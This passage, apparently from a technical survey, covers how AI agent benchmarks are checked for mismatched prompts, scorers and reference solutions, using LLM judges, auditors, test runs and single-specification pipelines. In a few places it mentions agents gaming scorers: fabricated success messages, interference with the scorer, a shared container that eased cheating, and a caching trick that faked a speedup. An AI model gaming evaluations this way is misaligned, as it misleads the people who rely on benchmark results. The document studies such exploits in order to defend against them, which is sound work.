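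Rewording the question affected 1-to-5 ratings of a summary's coherence about three times as much as it affected the next most sensitive kind of judgment. Answers to yes/no factual questions and choices between two texts were more stable. The coherence ratings were still the least stable when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five levels to two, so the number of levels doesn't fully explain the difference. The four kinds of question also used different items, none of which were benchmark tasks. The result is a good reason to rate a sample of tasks with several wordings, but we can't use it to predict how much their ratings would vary.

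Repeating a rating with the same prompt also matters, especially for judges that explore an environment. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a judge's repeated judgments agreed less often when it ran inside agent software than when the researchers called the model directly.

#### Averages that hide a fatal fault

In another of the airline examples, the expected behaviour includes offering travel insurance after the booking, which the policy forbids, and omits a confirmation that the policy requires. The judge flagged both faults and gave the task 6 out of 10. A filter with a cut-off of 5 would keep the task, even though a scorer that required the offer would fail every agent that followed the policy.

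Averaging several ratings has the same effect. A task that gets 5 for clarity, 5 for realism and 1 for agreement with the scorer averages 3.7. *JarvisGUI* avoids this by keeping only tasks with the top score of 5 on realism, coherence and ease of evaluation. But a judge that gives 5 to almost everything would still let the faulty tasks through.

### Ratings, comparisons and yes/no questions

A judge can also compare two tasks and choose the more coherent one, instead of giving each a number. This works well for checking whether a repair helped, because the two versions differ in only a few lines. It can't show that either version is usable, because the judge will choose one even if both are impossible. Judges also tend to prefer whichever option comes first, so each pair needs a second comparison in the opposite order. Ranking a large collection this way takes many comparisons, since 1,000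 tasks form 499,500 pairs.

Yes/no questions can target specific faults. For the sales.csv task, a judge could answer "Can the agent send an email with these tools?" and "Would an attempt that sends no email fail?" A "no" to either question is enough to reject the task and shows what needs repair. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) similarly had a model sort faults in generated environments into eight categories in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*.

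*ShellBench* (2026) gives some idea of how accurate such answers are, although its judge assesses agents' work rather than tasks. The judge decides whether short statements about a submission are true. It agreed with the human consensus on 250 of 278 decisions (89.9%), with a Cohen's κ of 0.75, which corrects for chance agreement. It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people had failed (16%) and failed 16 of the 202 that people had passed (8%).

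Suppose a judge of tasks made errors at the same rates, and a filter asked it five questions about each task and rejected the task after any "no". If the errors were independent, the filter would keep only about 11% of the tasks with a single fault, because the judge would have to miss that fault and answer the other four questions correctly. It would also discard about 34% of the sound tasks, because each question adds another chance of a false alarm. A pipeline that generates thousands of tasks with little effort can tolerate that loss. For a benchmark like TheAgentCompany, whose tasks take a lot of work to write, a person should check each "no" before discarding the task.

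## Using models to find specific mismatches in a benchmark

When a task gets a low coherence rating, someone still has to work out which part is wrong. An auditor, here a language model that can read a benchmark's files, reports each possible defect and its location. Researchers call each report a finding, and a person can confirm or reject it by reading the cited lines.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, have their auditor fill in five fields for each finding. For the sales.csv task with an email tool but the original scorer, a finding could look like this:

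| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Category | Evaluation (the alternatives are instruction and environment) |
| Severity | 2, a major defect |
| Evidence | The line of the scorer that searches report.txt, and the sentence of the prompt that asks for an email |
| Claim and consequence | The scorer never looks for an email, so an agent that sends the right figure and writes no file scores zero |
| Suggested fix | Check the manager's inbox for the figure |

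### From the task's files to a finding

Wang and colleagues' system, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses one agent to collect the material and another to judge it. Some benchmarks give each task a folder, while others keep all tasks in one data file, so the first agent downloads the benchmark and writes a script that lists each task's prompt, its reference answer, and where its tests and other files are. It also leaves notes on how the scoring works.

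The second agent, Claude Opus 4.7, then audits one task at a time. It has to open every listed file, compare the prompt with the reference answer and the tests, and cite evidence for each claim. If the evidence doesn't support a defect, it returns an empty list. The audit costs about $0.60 per task. In a second mode, the auditor also reads records of agents' attempts. On eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both ways, reading these records raised the share of tasks with a major finding by an average of 8.5 percentage points.

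*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, an auditor that needs only one model call per task. The prompt instructs the model to examine the reference solution, the scorer, the instruction and the environment before reporting findings. The model must merge findings that one repair would resolve and split faults that could be repaired separately. Without such rules, the number of findings would mean little. The model also gives a confidence score for each finding, but Tu and colleagues warn that these scores aren't calibrated, so a finding with a score of 0.9 could be wrong much more often than one time in ten.

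A second model can then try to refute the findings. *Veritas* applied this step to the scorers of 82 tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The auditor produced 723 findings, and the second model, which had to reject anything doubtful, kept 158. Most of the rejected findings described intended behaviour or exaggerated a fault, and only 4% came from misreading the code or inventing numbers. *Veritas* tested 70 of the remaining findings by running counterexamples, which confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Almost all the others were inconclusive because the reference solution itself didn't get full marks. This strict filter may also have removed real defects.

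### Separating task defects from agent errors

Wang and colleagues define a finding as a gap between what the prompt tells the agent and what the tests require. Everything the agent needs must come from the prompt, the supplied files or ordinary knowledge of the field. If the agent overlooks a clear requirement, makes a programming mistake or doesn't know a standard technique, the agent is at fault. The task is at fault if the tests contain a hidden requirement or accept only one of two reasonable readings of the prompt.

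To apply this distinction, the auditor imagines giving the prompt, without the tests, to five competent developers in the field. If most of them would write solutions that the tests reject, the task has a defect.

In a Terminal-Bench 2 task called install-windows-3.11, the agent has to run Windows 3.11 in an emulator that accepts keyboard input from other programs. The test sends its keystrokes through a connection at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`. The prompt doesn't mention this location, and the emulator offers several other ways to connect, so five developers would be unlikely to choose the same one. A human reviewer agreed that this was a defect.

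The severity scale uses the same thought experiment:

| Severity | What the developers could do with the prompt alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | Understand what is required, even if the work is very hard |
| 1 | Work out the expected approach with effort, though some would choose a reading that the tests reject |
| 2 | Not work it out with any amount of expertise, or the tests check something else |

The five-developers test is much better at revealing false fails than false passes. If the sales.csv scorer accepted either a correct email or the word "region" in a file, all five developers would send the email and pass, so the test wouldn't reveal that the word alone is enough. The auditor also has instructions to check whether the tests accept wrong solutions, but it has to look for those separately.

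The developers are also imaginary, and the auditor has already read the tests and the reference solution. Like the reviewers in *BOBA*, it may find the intended reading more obvious than someone who has seen only the prompt would.

### The audit of 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, without using records of attempts. The auditor reported at least one major defect in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with reported major defects was lowest in mathematics (13.2%), where most tasks have a numeric answer and a simple scorer, and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%).

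People then reviewed a sample of the findings. The share of an auditor's reports that are right is its precision.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Confirmed | Confirmed at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, from 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, from the same 12 | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, from SWE-bench Verified, using records of attempts | 25 | 92% | 96% |

These 12 benchmarks are among the most widely used, so the precision may not hold for the other 156. In some of the others, the auditor reported major defects in almost every task, including 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards and 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench. One fault in shared scoring code could explain this, but the auditor may also have misunderstood how those benchmarks work. The reviewers sampled neither benchmark, so 25.7% is the share of tasks that a model flagged, not a measured defect rate.

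Precision also depends on the reviewer. In one Toolathlon task, the agent has to list sources for 20 AI models and prefer official websites to code repositories. The auditor objected that the only accepted source for one model was a stranger's personal copy of a repository. This finding looks plausible, but the reviewer rejected it, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

The auditor found 14 of 21 defects that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had repaired, which puts its estimated recall (the share of real defects it finds) at 67%. Counting partial matches raises this to 17 defects (81%), but a partial match could be as weak as noticing the problem without reporting it. One of the four defects it missed completely was a hidden requirement in the query-optimize task, whose tests failed any agent that changed the database file.

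The true recall may be lower than 67%, because the maintainers' list probably favours defects that a model like Claude Opus 4.6 can find. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maintainers found the defects through users' reports and an audit by language models, which they later tested with Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues used the same model for this comparison, although the two audits were separate. Wang and colleagues also left out repairs to memory limits, so the figure doesn't cover that kind of missing resource.

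### BenchGuard on two scientific benchmarks

Tu and colleagues first used BenchGuard to audit ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. They found 12 defects, and the benchmark's developers confirmed all of them. One prompt specifies a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecules, but the scorer checks for names such as "Foscarnet". Another prompt names one input file, but the reference solution reads a different one. Experts had missed both defects in several rounds of review.

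The second benchmark, BIXBench, has 205 bioinformatics tasks. Tu and colleagues audited 50 of these that other experts had already reviewed without BenchGuard. Those experts had revised 17 tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 defects.

| | ScienceAgentBench | BIXBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks audited | 102 | 50 |
| Known defects | 12, found by BenchGuard | 24, found by experts |
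| Found by the best single model | 10 | 13 |
| Found by at least one of five models | 11 | 20 |
| Cost of all five models | $22.72 | $14.38 |

On BIXBench, the five models identified 20 of the 24 defects and partly identified three more. All of them missed an ambiguous use of the term "frequency ratio". A language model judged whether each finding matched an expert's revision. When two other models did the judging, the totals were 19 and 17. Of the 24 defects, 21 were vague or incomplete questions, so the result provides little evidence of how well BenchGuard finds scorers that accept wrong answers.

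Using five models also produced many false alarms. Together they reported 383 findings on the 50 BIXBench tasks, and 111 of these at least partly matched an expert's revision. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 and judged that 24 were probably serious contradictions. These 24 concerned only five tasks, because several models had reported the same problems. The rest were mainly generic complaints about scoring, objections to defensible scientific choices and requests for information that the agent already had. Only about 35% of the findings pointed to a known or probable defect. Sorting them took less than an hour. Accepting only defects that at least three models had found would have reduced the number caught from 20 to 11.

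### Why an auditor's own discoveries can't measure what it misses

BenchGuard's 11 out of 12 on ScienceAgentBench doesn't show better recall than its 20 out of 24 on BIXBench, because BenchGuard itself supplied the list of 12. Suppose a benchmark has 30 defects and an auditor finds 12, all of which the benchmark's authors confirm. If a second run finds the same 12, the auditor appears to have perfect recall, although it has found only 40% of the defects. The authors' confirmation shows that the 12 are real, but it doesn't add the 18 missed defects to the list.

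Tu and colleagues acknowledge this. The list is still useful for comparing models, since the best model found 10 of the defects and the other four found 7 each. To measure recall, researchers need a list of defects that doesn't depend on the auditor.

The experts' revisions of BIXBench are an incomplete list of its mismatches. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples that the question never mentions. All five models reported this mismatch, but the experts had not.

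People can also review every task in a random sample, including those the auditing system did not flag. Buchanan and colleagues did this for 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. Their auditing system flagged 14 tasks, and reviewers confirmed that 12 (86%) were defective. The reviewers also found defects that the system had missed, including a wrong stored answer and a scorer whose results varied between runs.

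Researchers can also plant defects. *Veritas* ran its auditor on one correct scorer and one with a planted fault, and the auditor reported only the planted fault. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted defects in records of agents' work, not in benchmark tasks. When a record contained two defects, auditors reported exactly one of them in 62–100% of cases and both in at most 33%. The auditors' instructions said there was only one, which may have led them to stop early. The list of planted defects can also be wrong. In the first version of that test, a planted change accidentally broke a second rule, and auditors that correctly reported this lost marks.

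### How the number of defective tasks affects precision

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and 100 of them are defective. An auditor catches 80% of the defective tasks and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The auditor is right about 890 of the 1,000 tasks, but only 80 of its 170 flags are correct, a precision of 47%. Sound tasks are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces more flags than the defective tasks do. In general, if d is the share of defective tasks, r the auditor's recall and f the share of sound tasks it wrongly flags, its precision is

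dr / (dr + (1 − d)f).

An auditor's precision depends on the share of items that are defective, so an auditor with a precision of 86% on the Harbor-Index sample could still be wrong about most of the items it flags on a cleaner benchmark. In the Harbor-Index sample, at least 12 of the 34 tasks (35%) were defective, and an auditor with r = 0.8 and f = 0.1 would have a precision of 81%. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), experts had found faults in 9 of 373 multiple-choice questions (2.4%), and the same auditor would have a precision of about 17%.

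An error rate of 10% among sound tasks may also be optimistic. Buchanan and colleagues compared their system's flags with the 28 of 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired. The system's precision was 57.1% and its recall 71.4%, which corresponds to 35 flags, 20 of them correct. The other 15 flags were among the 61 tasks that the maintainers did not repair, a rate of 25%. With that rate and the same recall, only 24% of flags would be correct on a benchmark where a tenth of the tasks are defective. These rates are rough, because the system was used to help choose the repairs and some of the 15 tasks may have defects that nobody repaired.

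*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) gives an example of low precision. It flagged cybersecurity questions when several models disagreed with the stored answer, then used a model with a search tool to check the flags. Only 23.8% of the flagged questions that the model checked had a wrong stored answer.

### Deleting flagged tasks or sending them to a reviewer

In the example with 1,000 tasks, deleting everything the auditor flags removes 90 sound tasks along with 80 defective ones. Of the remaining 830 tasks, 20 are defective, so the defect rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. A reviewer who judges all 170 flags correctly can keep the sound tasks and repair the defective ones. This leaves 1,000 tasks, 170 more than deletion does, with a slightly lower defect rate of 2%.

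Deleting flagged tasks can also make a benchmark easier, because an auditor may be more likely to flag hard tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed tasks with major findings from SWE-bench Verified, the leading system's score rose from 79.2% to 84.1%. It rose to 90.8% when they also removed tasks with only minor findings. A competent developer can solve a task with only minor defects, according to the auditor's own scale, so the higher score doesn't show that all the removed tasks were broken. Wang and colleagues warn that developers could selectively leave out flagged tasks to raise their scores, and they published the evidence for every finding so that others can dispute it.

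A task can still be a useful measure after it is repaired. When the Terminal-Bench maintainers repaired their 28 tasks, the pass rate on five of them rose from at most 15% to over 50%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of 731 coding tasks and ended with 642, so it repaired most of the 480. A model produced some of the flags by comparing each prompt with its tests and reference solution, and a person reviewed the flags.

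A person should also approve the repairs. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs removed only the symptom, for instance by loosening a text pattern in the scorer without clarifying the task. Their system can propose changes, but only a maintainer can accept them.

Reviewers who have time to check only some of the flagged tasks need the most suspicious ones first. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures precision among the k highest-ranked tasks. Its method looks for questions with low discrimination, which Zheng and colleagues also measured. Up to 84% of the questions it flagged were flawed, depending on the benchmark.

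Reviewers should also check some unflagged tasks, or they will never see the 20 defective ones that the auditor missed. A random sample of 100 from the 830 unflagged tasks would contain two or three of them on average. Such a sample would often show that the auditor misses defects, but it is too small to estimate accurately how many.

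## Test runs and building every part from one specification

An auditor that only reads a task's files can miss faults that appear as soon as the task runs, such as a program that doesn't start. Running a task also produces a definite score. But each run tests the scorer on only one attempt, so the result depends on the choice of attempts.

### What each kind of test run can reveal

The easiest test is to run a do-nothing agent, which should score zero. If it passes a task, as it does on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, either the task starts in a finished state or the scorer gives credit for missing work. The next easiest test is to replay the reference solution. If it fails, at least one of the solution, the environment and the scorer is wrong, but the run alone doesn't show which.

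The original sales.csv task passes both tests. An empty run scores zero because it leaves no report.txt, and the reference solution writes that file and gets full marks. Neither test reveals that the scorer accepts any report.txt containing "region", because neither compares anything with the prompt.

To bring the prompt in, someone has to write attempts from it. A valid alternative does what the prompt asks in a different way from the reference solution, and it should pass. A near miss gets almost everything right but breaks one requirement, so it should fail. Once the sales.csv task has an email tool, four attempts are enough to expose its scorer:

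| Attempt | Correct verdict | Scorer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Reference solution: writes about the region in report.txt, sends no email | Fail | Pass |
| Valid alternative: emails the right figure, writes no file | Pass | Fail |
| Near miss: emails the wrong region's figure and saves the message as report.txt | Fail | Pass |

Mutation testing checks whether a set of attempts is varied enough by removing one condition from the scorer and rerunning every attempt. If no verdict changes, the attempts could not have revealed that the condition was missing. For example, if the sales.csv scorer stops searching for "region" and only requires report.txt to exist, none of the four verdicts changes. The set therefore needs another attempt, such as one that produces an empty report.txt. Mutation testing can't identify a condition that the scorer never had, such as a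 check of the manager's inbox.

Real agents also find approaches that no task author thought of. Someone has to inspect the passing attempts, because pass rates alone, like those Benchmark Factory compares between stronger and weaker models, don't show whether an agent did the task properly or took a shortcut.

### Checks on Beam's training tasks

Reflection, the company that developed the Beam model, combined most of these tests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the reference solution of a command-line task had to score 1.0 in each of five runs, and a do-nothing script had to score 0.0 in each of five. Repeating the runs exposes scorers that give inconsistent results, but it mostly removes the worst ones. A scorer that wrongly fails the reference solution 10% of the time still has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing it in all five runs.

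An LLM judge then applied more than 15 quality checks. One compared the behaviour the scorer tests with the requirements an agent could read in the prompt or infer from the environment. Human experts compared the judge's decisions with what each check was supposed to find, and the developers widened the definitions when new faults appeared. For example, some generated tasks treated a program as a black box, although the agent could open the file and work out how it functioned.

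Next, live agents attempted the tasks. The developers discarded any task that a strong model failed in every attempt, though they acknowledged that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible. Losing some solvable tasks is acceptable for training data, but on a benchmark this filter would remove the hardest sound tasks along with the broken ones. A judge inspected the successful attempts for exploits and for problems such as missing tools.

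For software-engineering tasks, two agents compared the prompt with the hidden tests. The first looked for reasonable programs that the tests would reject and, where practical, wrote and ran one. The second looked for incomplete programs that would pass, but had to list the requirements that follow from the prompt and the starting code before it opened the tests. This order avoids the weakness of reviews like *BOBA*'s, in which the reviewers had already seen the tests.

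Reflection also generated command-line tasks itself. A model wrote a prompt based on a web page, and a coding agent then built the rest of the task. Because these were separate steps, the parts could end up inconsistent. If the coding agent couldn't satisfy the rule-based checks and the judge within ten rounds, the pipeline dropped the task. The scorer initially ran in the same container as the agent under test, but the developers later separated them because sharing a container made cheating too easy.

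Across all subjects, Reflection reduced several million candidate tasks to nearly one million. It also selected for difficulty, so this reduction doesn't show how many candidates were incoherent.

### How well models write scorers

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used prepared attempts to evaluate scorers written by models. Nineteen models received the prompts and environments of 222 tasks from six existing agent benchmarks, and each model wrote a scorer for each task. The study then ran the scorers on 4,993 attempts that the models had not seen.

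| Group | Attempts | Correct verdict | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | Pass | The benchmark's stored solution |
| Valid variants | 1,344 | Pass | Different formatting, or another way of doing the work |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | Fail | Unfinished work, a wrong value or a harmful side effect |
| Attacks | 798 | Fail | A fabricated success message, or interference with the scorer |

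The correct verdicts also needed checking. Yin and colleagues ran each benchmark's own scorer on the attempts, settled disagreements by checking the task's requirements, and used mutation testing to see whether the attempts covered every condition. These checks led them to exclude 45 of the original 267 tasks. They excluded 35 of these, all from Terminal-Bench, because of a single fault in the shared code that read the test results, which counted skipped tests as passed.

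All 19 models wrote scorers that were better at rejecting wrong attempts than at accepting correct ones. Depending on the model, the scorers accepted 21.1–70.2% of correct attempts and rejected 79.2–96.3% of wrong ones. If A is the percentage of correct attempts accepted and R the percentage of wrong attempts rejected, the overall score is

A + R − 100.

A scorer that always gives the same verdict gets 0, and a perfect one gets 100. When all models ran in the same agent software, GPT-6-astra did best, with a score of about 62 (A = 67.4, R = 94.6). Claude Opus 4.8 reached 66.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software.

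Resistance to cheating can therefore be a misleading measure of quality. On tasks that depend on the final state of an environment, GPT-5.6-sol's scorers accepted none of the attacks, but they also accepted only 23% of the correct attempts.

In the records of nine models, 88–96% of the wrongly rejected attempts came from scorers that rejected every attempt at their task, including the reference solution. Replaying the reference solution would have exposed all of these scorers, but the models didn't have it. Replay is therefore much more useful here than in the sales.csv task. A do-nothing agent would have exposed none of these scorers, because a scorer should reject an empty run.

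One of the failed scorers was for a banking task. GPT-6-astra's list of permitted tools left out one that looks up a customer's past disputes. The lookup changes nothing and the rules allow it, but the scorer treated it as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine correct attempts. The model had tested its scorer with an attempt that didn't use the lookup. Even that attempt never passed, because the model had already used up its budget for running code.

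Yin and colleagues traced the failures of 16 scorers from 12 tasks to conditions that the tasks didn't justify. In eight cases, the model had tested its scorer only with solutions that the mistaken condition allowed. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have come from the same misreading as the scorer. In the other eight, no intended solution had passed the scorer before the model submitted it. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain known failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

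### Writing a scorer without a reference solution

*Veritas*, which shares three authors with VerifierBench, tries to improve generated scorers by changing the model's instructions and materials. A coding agent writes the scorer from the task statement and the environment's initial state, without a reference solution, official tests or earlier attempts.

The instructions begin with a list of the evidence the scorer will receive at run time. If this evidence can't show whether an attempt met a requirement, the agent must declare the requirement unchecked and not invent a substitute. Under this rule, a scorer for the sales.csv task that had access only to files would have to leave the email unchecked, and could not search report.txt for a word instead. If the agent under test claims to have done something but the database shows otherwise, the scorer must go by the database.

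The agent can also search a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking for obligations that the task statement omits. A rule found this way would become a hidden requirement if the agent under test could not have known it.

The instructions end with nine writing principles, under which the agent should judge outcomes, accept correct work in an unexpected form, and use the loosest condition that still separates right from wrong. A test run follows. If the scorer crashes or accepts an attempt known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the agent rewrites it once.

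The table compares this method with seven ordinary coding agents that ran the same model, GLM-5.2. The values are Cohen's κ for agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts, and a missing verdict counts as an error.

| Benchmark | *Veritas* | Best of the seven ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.465 | 0.387 |
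| TB-Science | 0.548 | 0.474 |

The writing principles mattered most on τ²-bench. Without them, agreement fell to 0.250, below the 0.563 that the same coding agent reached with no additions. The evidence list and the rule library led the agent to write more conditions, which rejected more correct attempts.

Even with the principles, the scorers for Terminal-Bench accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The advantage also depended on the model. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than *Veritas* on three of the benchmarks. The official verdicts were treated as correct, so a generated scorer was marked wrong even when it was rightly stricter than the official one. Even so, any pipeline should replay a reference solution before using scorers of this quality.

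### Anchor's single constraint program

Test runs can find disagreements only after someone has created the parts. Anchor, the pipeline by Rana and Ivanov, is meant to keep the disagreements from arising. It works in five steps:

1. An expert describes a kind of business task: the records involved, the decisions to make, the rules, and the goal, which is usually to spend as little as possible.
2. An engineer turns the description into a constraint program. This lists the unknown quantities, the conditions they must satisfy and the value to optimise.
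3. The pipeline chooses the details of one task, such as customers, stock, prices and deadlines.
4. A solver searches for a plan that meets every condition and certifies that no plan does better. If it can't, the pipeline discards these details and tries others.
5. Four generators convert the solved program into the prompt, the starting database, the reference solution and the scorer.

In one of the simplest tasks, four customers have ordered 4, 7, 12 and 9 office panels, due in six to eight days. The warehouse holds 27, five fewer than they need. The panels sell for $442.85 each, and the newly purchased ones must leave a margin of at least 28.7%, so they may cost at most $315.75 on average. Four offers are available:

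| Delivery | Price per panel | Quantity | Arrives after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | $380.63 | 3–31 | 3 days | Margin of only 14% |
| Priority | $278.72 | 11–31 | 6 days | Acceptable |
| Scheduled freight | $253.30 | 9–16 | 12 days | Too late |
| Bulk container | $143.53 | 18–31 | 18 days | Too late |

The reference solution buys 11 panels, the supplier's minimum, by priority delivery for $3,065.92. These panels cover the two earliest orders, and the stock covers the others. The agent reads the orders and the margin rule in the prompt and finds the suppliers in the database. The scorer checks the quantities, dates, prices and margin in the final database.

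The required margin is a single number in the program, which appears as 28.7% in the prompt and as 0.287 in the scorer. If someone lowered it to 10%, both would change and the solver would look for a plan again with express delivery allowed. If different people had written the prompt and the scorer, one of them could easily have kept the old value.

Rana and Ivanov used Anchor to create ERP-Bench, whose 300 tasks cover 29 patterns of purchasing and manufacturing work. Generating the tasks took about 11 minutes, during which the pipeline discarded 732 sets of task details. Ten practitioners contributed about 20 hours of interviews and 20 hours of review. Those 40 hours come to about eight minutes per task, but they exclude the time engineers spent writing the program and the generators, so we can't compare them directly with the 3,000 hours spent on TheAgentCompany.

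A do-nothing agent passed none of the 300 tasks, and the reference solution got full marks on all of them. Deriving the parts from one program was not enough to prevent false passes by the do-nothing agent, because two types of task would have rewarded inactivity. One type asks the agent to repair a broken purchasing or production plan with as few changes as possible, and an agent that changes nothing has made the fewest. The other asks it to decide which orders to accept. Rana and Ivanov therefore added rules that set the score to zero if the agent leaves the relevant records or the broken plan untouched.

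The second result does not rule out wrong business rules, because the solution and the scorer come from the same program. A wrong rule would appear in both, and the replay would still succeed. Replay mainly tests whether the generators translated the program consistently and whether the plan works in the real business software.

Agents' attempts provide another test. If an attempt satisfied every condition and cost less than the certified optimum, the program or the scorer would have to be wrong. None of the 16,159 attempts did. Typing a false low price into a purchase order wouldn't have helped an agent, because the scorer calculates the cost from the supplier's offer. The test can't reveal a missing rule if breaking that rule doesn't make a plan cheaper.

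One mistake in the program can spoil every task in a pattern, about ten on average, but correcting the program once repairs every affected task. Rana and Ivanov don't compare ERP-Bench with similar tasks whose parts were written separately, so it isn't known how many faults the method prevents.

### Tying the parts together without a solver

Few tasks come with a constraint program, but their parts can be connected in looser ways. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B explore an environment and then write a task in a format called Code-as-Task. Each task consists of a prompt, a scoring function, an example solution and three failure cases. The pipeline keeps a task only if the example solution passes the scoring function and all three failure cases fail it.

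Only 5.2% of the generated tasks met these conditions. To see what each part of the pipeline contributes, one of the researchers inspected 50 attempts at shop customer-service tasks from each version of it. Requiring a working example solution removed many impossible tasks but increased the number of false passes. To see how a filter could do this, suppose that 5 of 100 scoring functions accept everything and that the example solution passes 10% of the other 95. The filter keeps all five lenient functions and about ten others, so the lenient share rises from 5% to about a third.

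Adding the failure cases removed these functions, and the researcher found no false passes among the 50 attempts. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because even if 5% of attempts were false passes, a sample of 50 would contain none about 8% of the time. All the attempts also came from Llama-3.1-8B, and a stronger agent might find more shortcuts.

Many of the remaining tasks were impossible because the prompt left out necessary information. One prompt asked the agent to return "one of my latest orders" without specifying which. The example solution can still pass, because the model that wrote it had the missing information. In Code-as-Task, every part except the prompt is code, so running the code checks only whether the coded parts are consistent with one another. Zhou and colleagues leave incomplete prompts as an open problem.

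*PhoneWorld* builds imitation phone apps from screenshots and recordings of real ones, and writes each task and its scorer together. Both draw on the app's fixed content, such as its products, and on a database of things the user can change, such as the shopping cart. If the goal is to add a certain product to the cart, the product must exist, the app must have a working cart, and the scorer looks for the product in the cart's database records. This guards against missing tools and invented material, although a scorer could still check only part of the goal. The pipeline produced 7,936 tasks for 34 apps, and 120 audited tasks form the benchmark. It also collected 3,354 attempts that the scorers marked as successful, so this number isn't evidence that the scorers are right.

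*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) bases its tasks on existing material. Each of the 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 programming jobs on the same code. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it for successive versions of the language. The prompt refers to the official specification, and the scorer runs Lua's official tests. For other tasks, the common source is a project's release notes or the recorded behaviour of an older program.

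Each prompt also states which commands or functions the scorer will use to test the agent's program and which outputs must match. The scorer tests the program only through this interface, so a correct program can't fail because of its internal structure. The exceptions are a few checks that read the source code to enforce rules stated in the prompt.

Long chains require this precision because an agent solves a task only if it passes every step. If 2% of steps contained a hidden requirement that agents always missed, about 15% of eight-step tasks would be unsolvable (1 − 0.98⁸).

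Zeng and colleagues still relied on people and test runs. Every step has a reference solution, and software engineers reviewed each task's design and later compared every prompt with its scorer. Deliberate attacks exposed faults in early scorers. One of these measured how much an agent sped up an encryption function. The reference solution made the function 38 times faster, but a program that stored earlier results and returned them for repeated inputs appeared to make it 194 times faster. The scorer now changes the input for every measurement.

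| Method | Common source of the parts | Where a mismatch can still enter |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | A solved constraint program | A wrong rule, or its translation into a prompt |
| Code-as-Task | None, but one model writes all the parts together | The prompt, which no code checks |
| *PhoneWorld* | The content and database of an imitation app | A scorer that checks only part of the goal |
| *Multi-step SWE* | A standard, release notes or an existing program | A graded detail that neither the prompt nor the source states |

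### What a common specification can't guarantee

Suppose a specification for the sales.csv task defines the region whose revenue "fell most" as the one with the largest percentage drop, which in the earlier figures is the South. The prompt asks for the largest percentage drop, the reference solution emails the South's figure, and the scorer checks for that figure, so the parts agree. But if the manager wanted to know where the company had lost the most money, the answer should have been the North. Comparing the parts can't reveal this error, so someone who knows what the manager needs has to review the specification.

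The prompt can also be unclear even when the specification is right. A constraint program has to define "fell most" exactly, but the sentence generated from it can leave out the definition.

ERP-Bench contains a small example of such a loss. In the office panel task, the prompt gives one customer's budget as $1,922, while the scorer uses $1,921.97. An order for exactly $1,922 would satisfy the prompt but fail the check. The difference is harmless in this task because the scorer also requires the list price, which brings the order to $1,771.40. If the price were closer to the budget, the difference could cause a false fail.

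Other tasks are hard to specify. Rana and Ivanov exclude tasks that depend on negotiation, persuasion or a manager's judgement, and those whose results don't appear in the database. A specification for a reply to an unhappy customer could state the recipient and the refund amount, but it couldn't give an exact condition for whether the reply is considerate. A scorer that checked only the recipient and the amount would again be using proxies for the quality of the reply.

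Realism also still conflicts with easy scoring. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that their prompts are more explicit than many real requests at work. Reflection faced the same conflict with science questions. When the stored answer was 3.5 m/s, LLM judges were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s, so the developers rewrote such questions to specify the units and the precision. For some command-line tasks, they deliberately kept the prompts vague by leaving out requirements that an agent could infer. If such a prompt doesn't specify a file format, for example, the scorer must be able to read any format that a reasonable person might choose.

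## Whether human authors make fewer of these mistakes

A person who writes a whole task keeps its specification in mind. In the ClawEnvKit paper, Li, Li and colleagues relied on this idea to claim that human authors naturally avoid mismatches, but their comparison couldn't test that claim.

A person writing the sales.csv task would want to know whether an agent can find the declining region and report it. With that purpose in mind, they would notice that searching a file for the word "region" checks neither the figure nor the email. If they tried the task, they would find no way to send the email. A reviewer might then ask why the scorer never checks the manager's inbox. A generator that writes each part in a separate call has none of these safeguards unless someone adds them.

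### People who write every part

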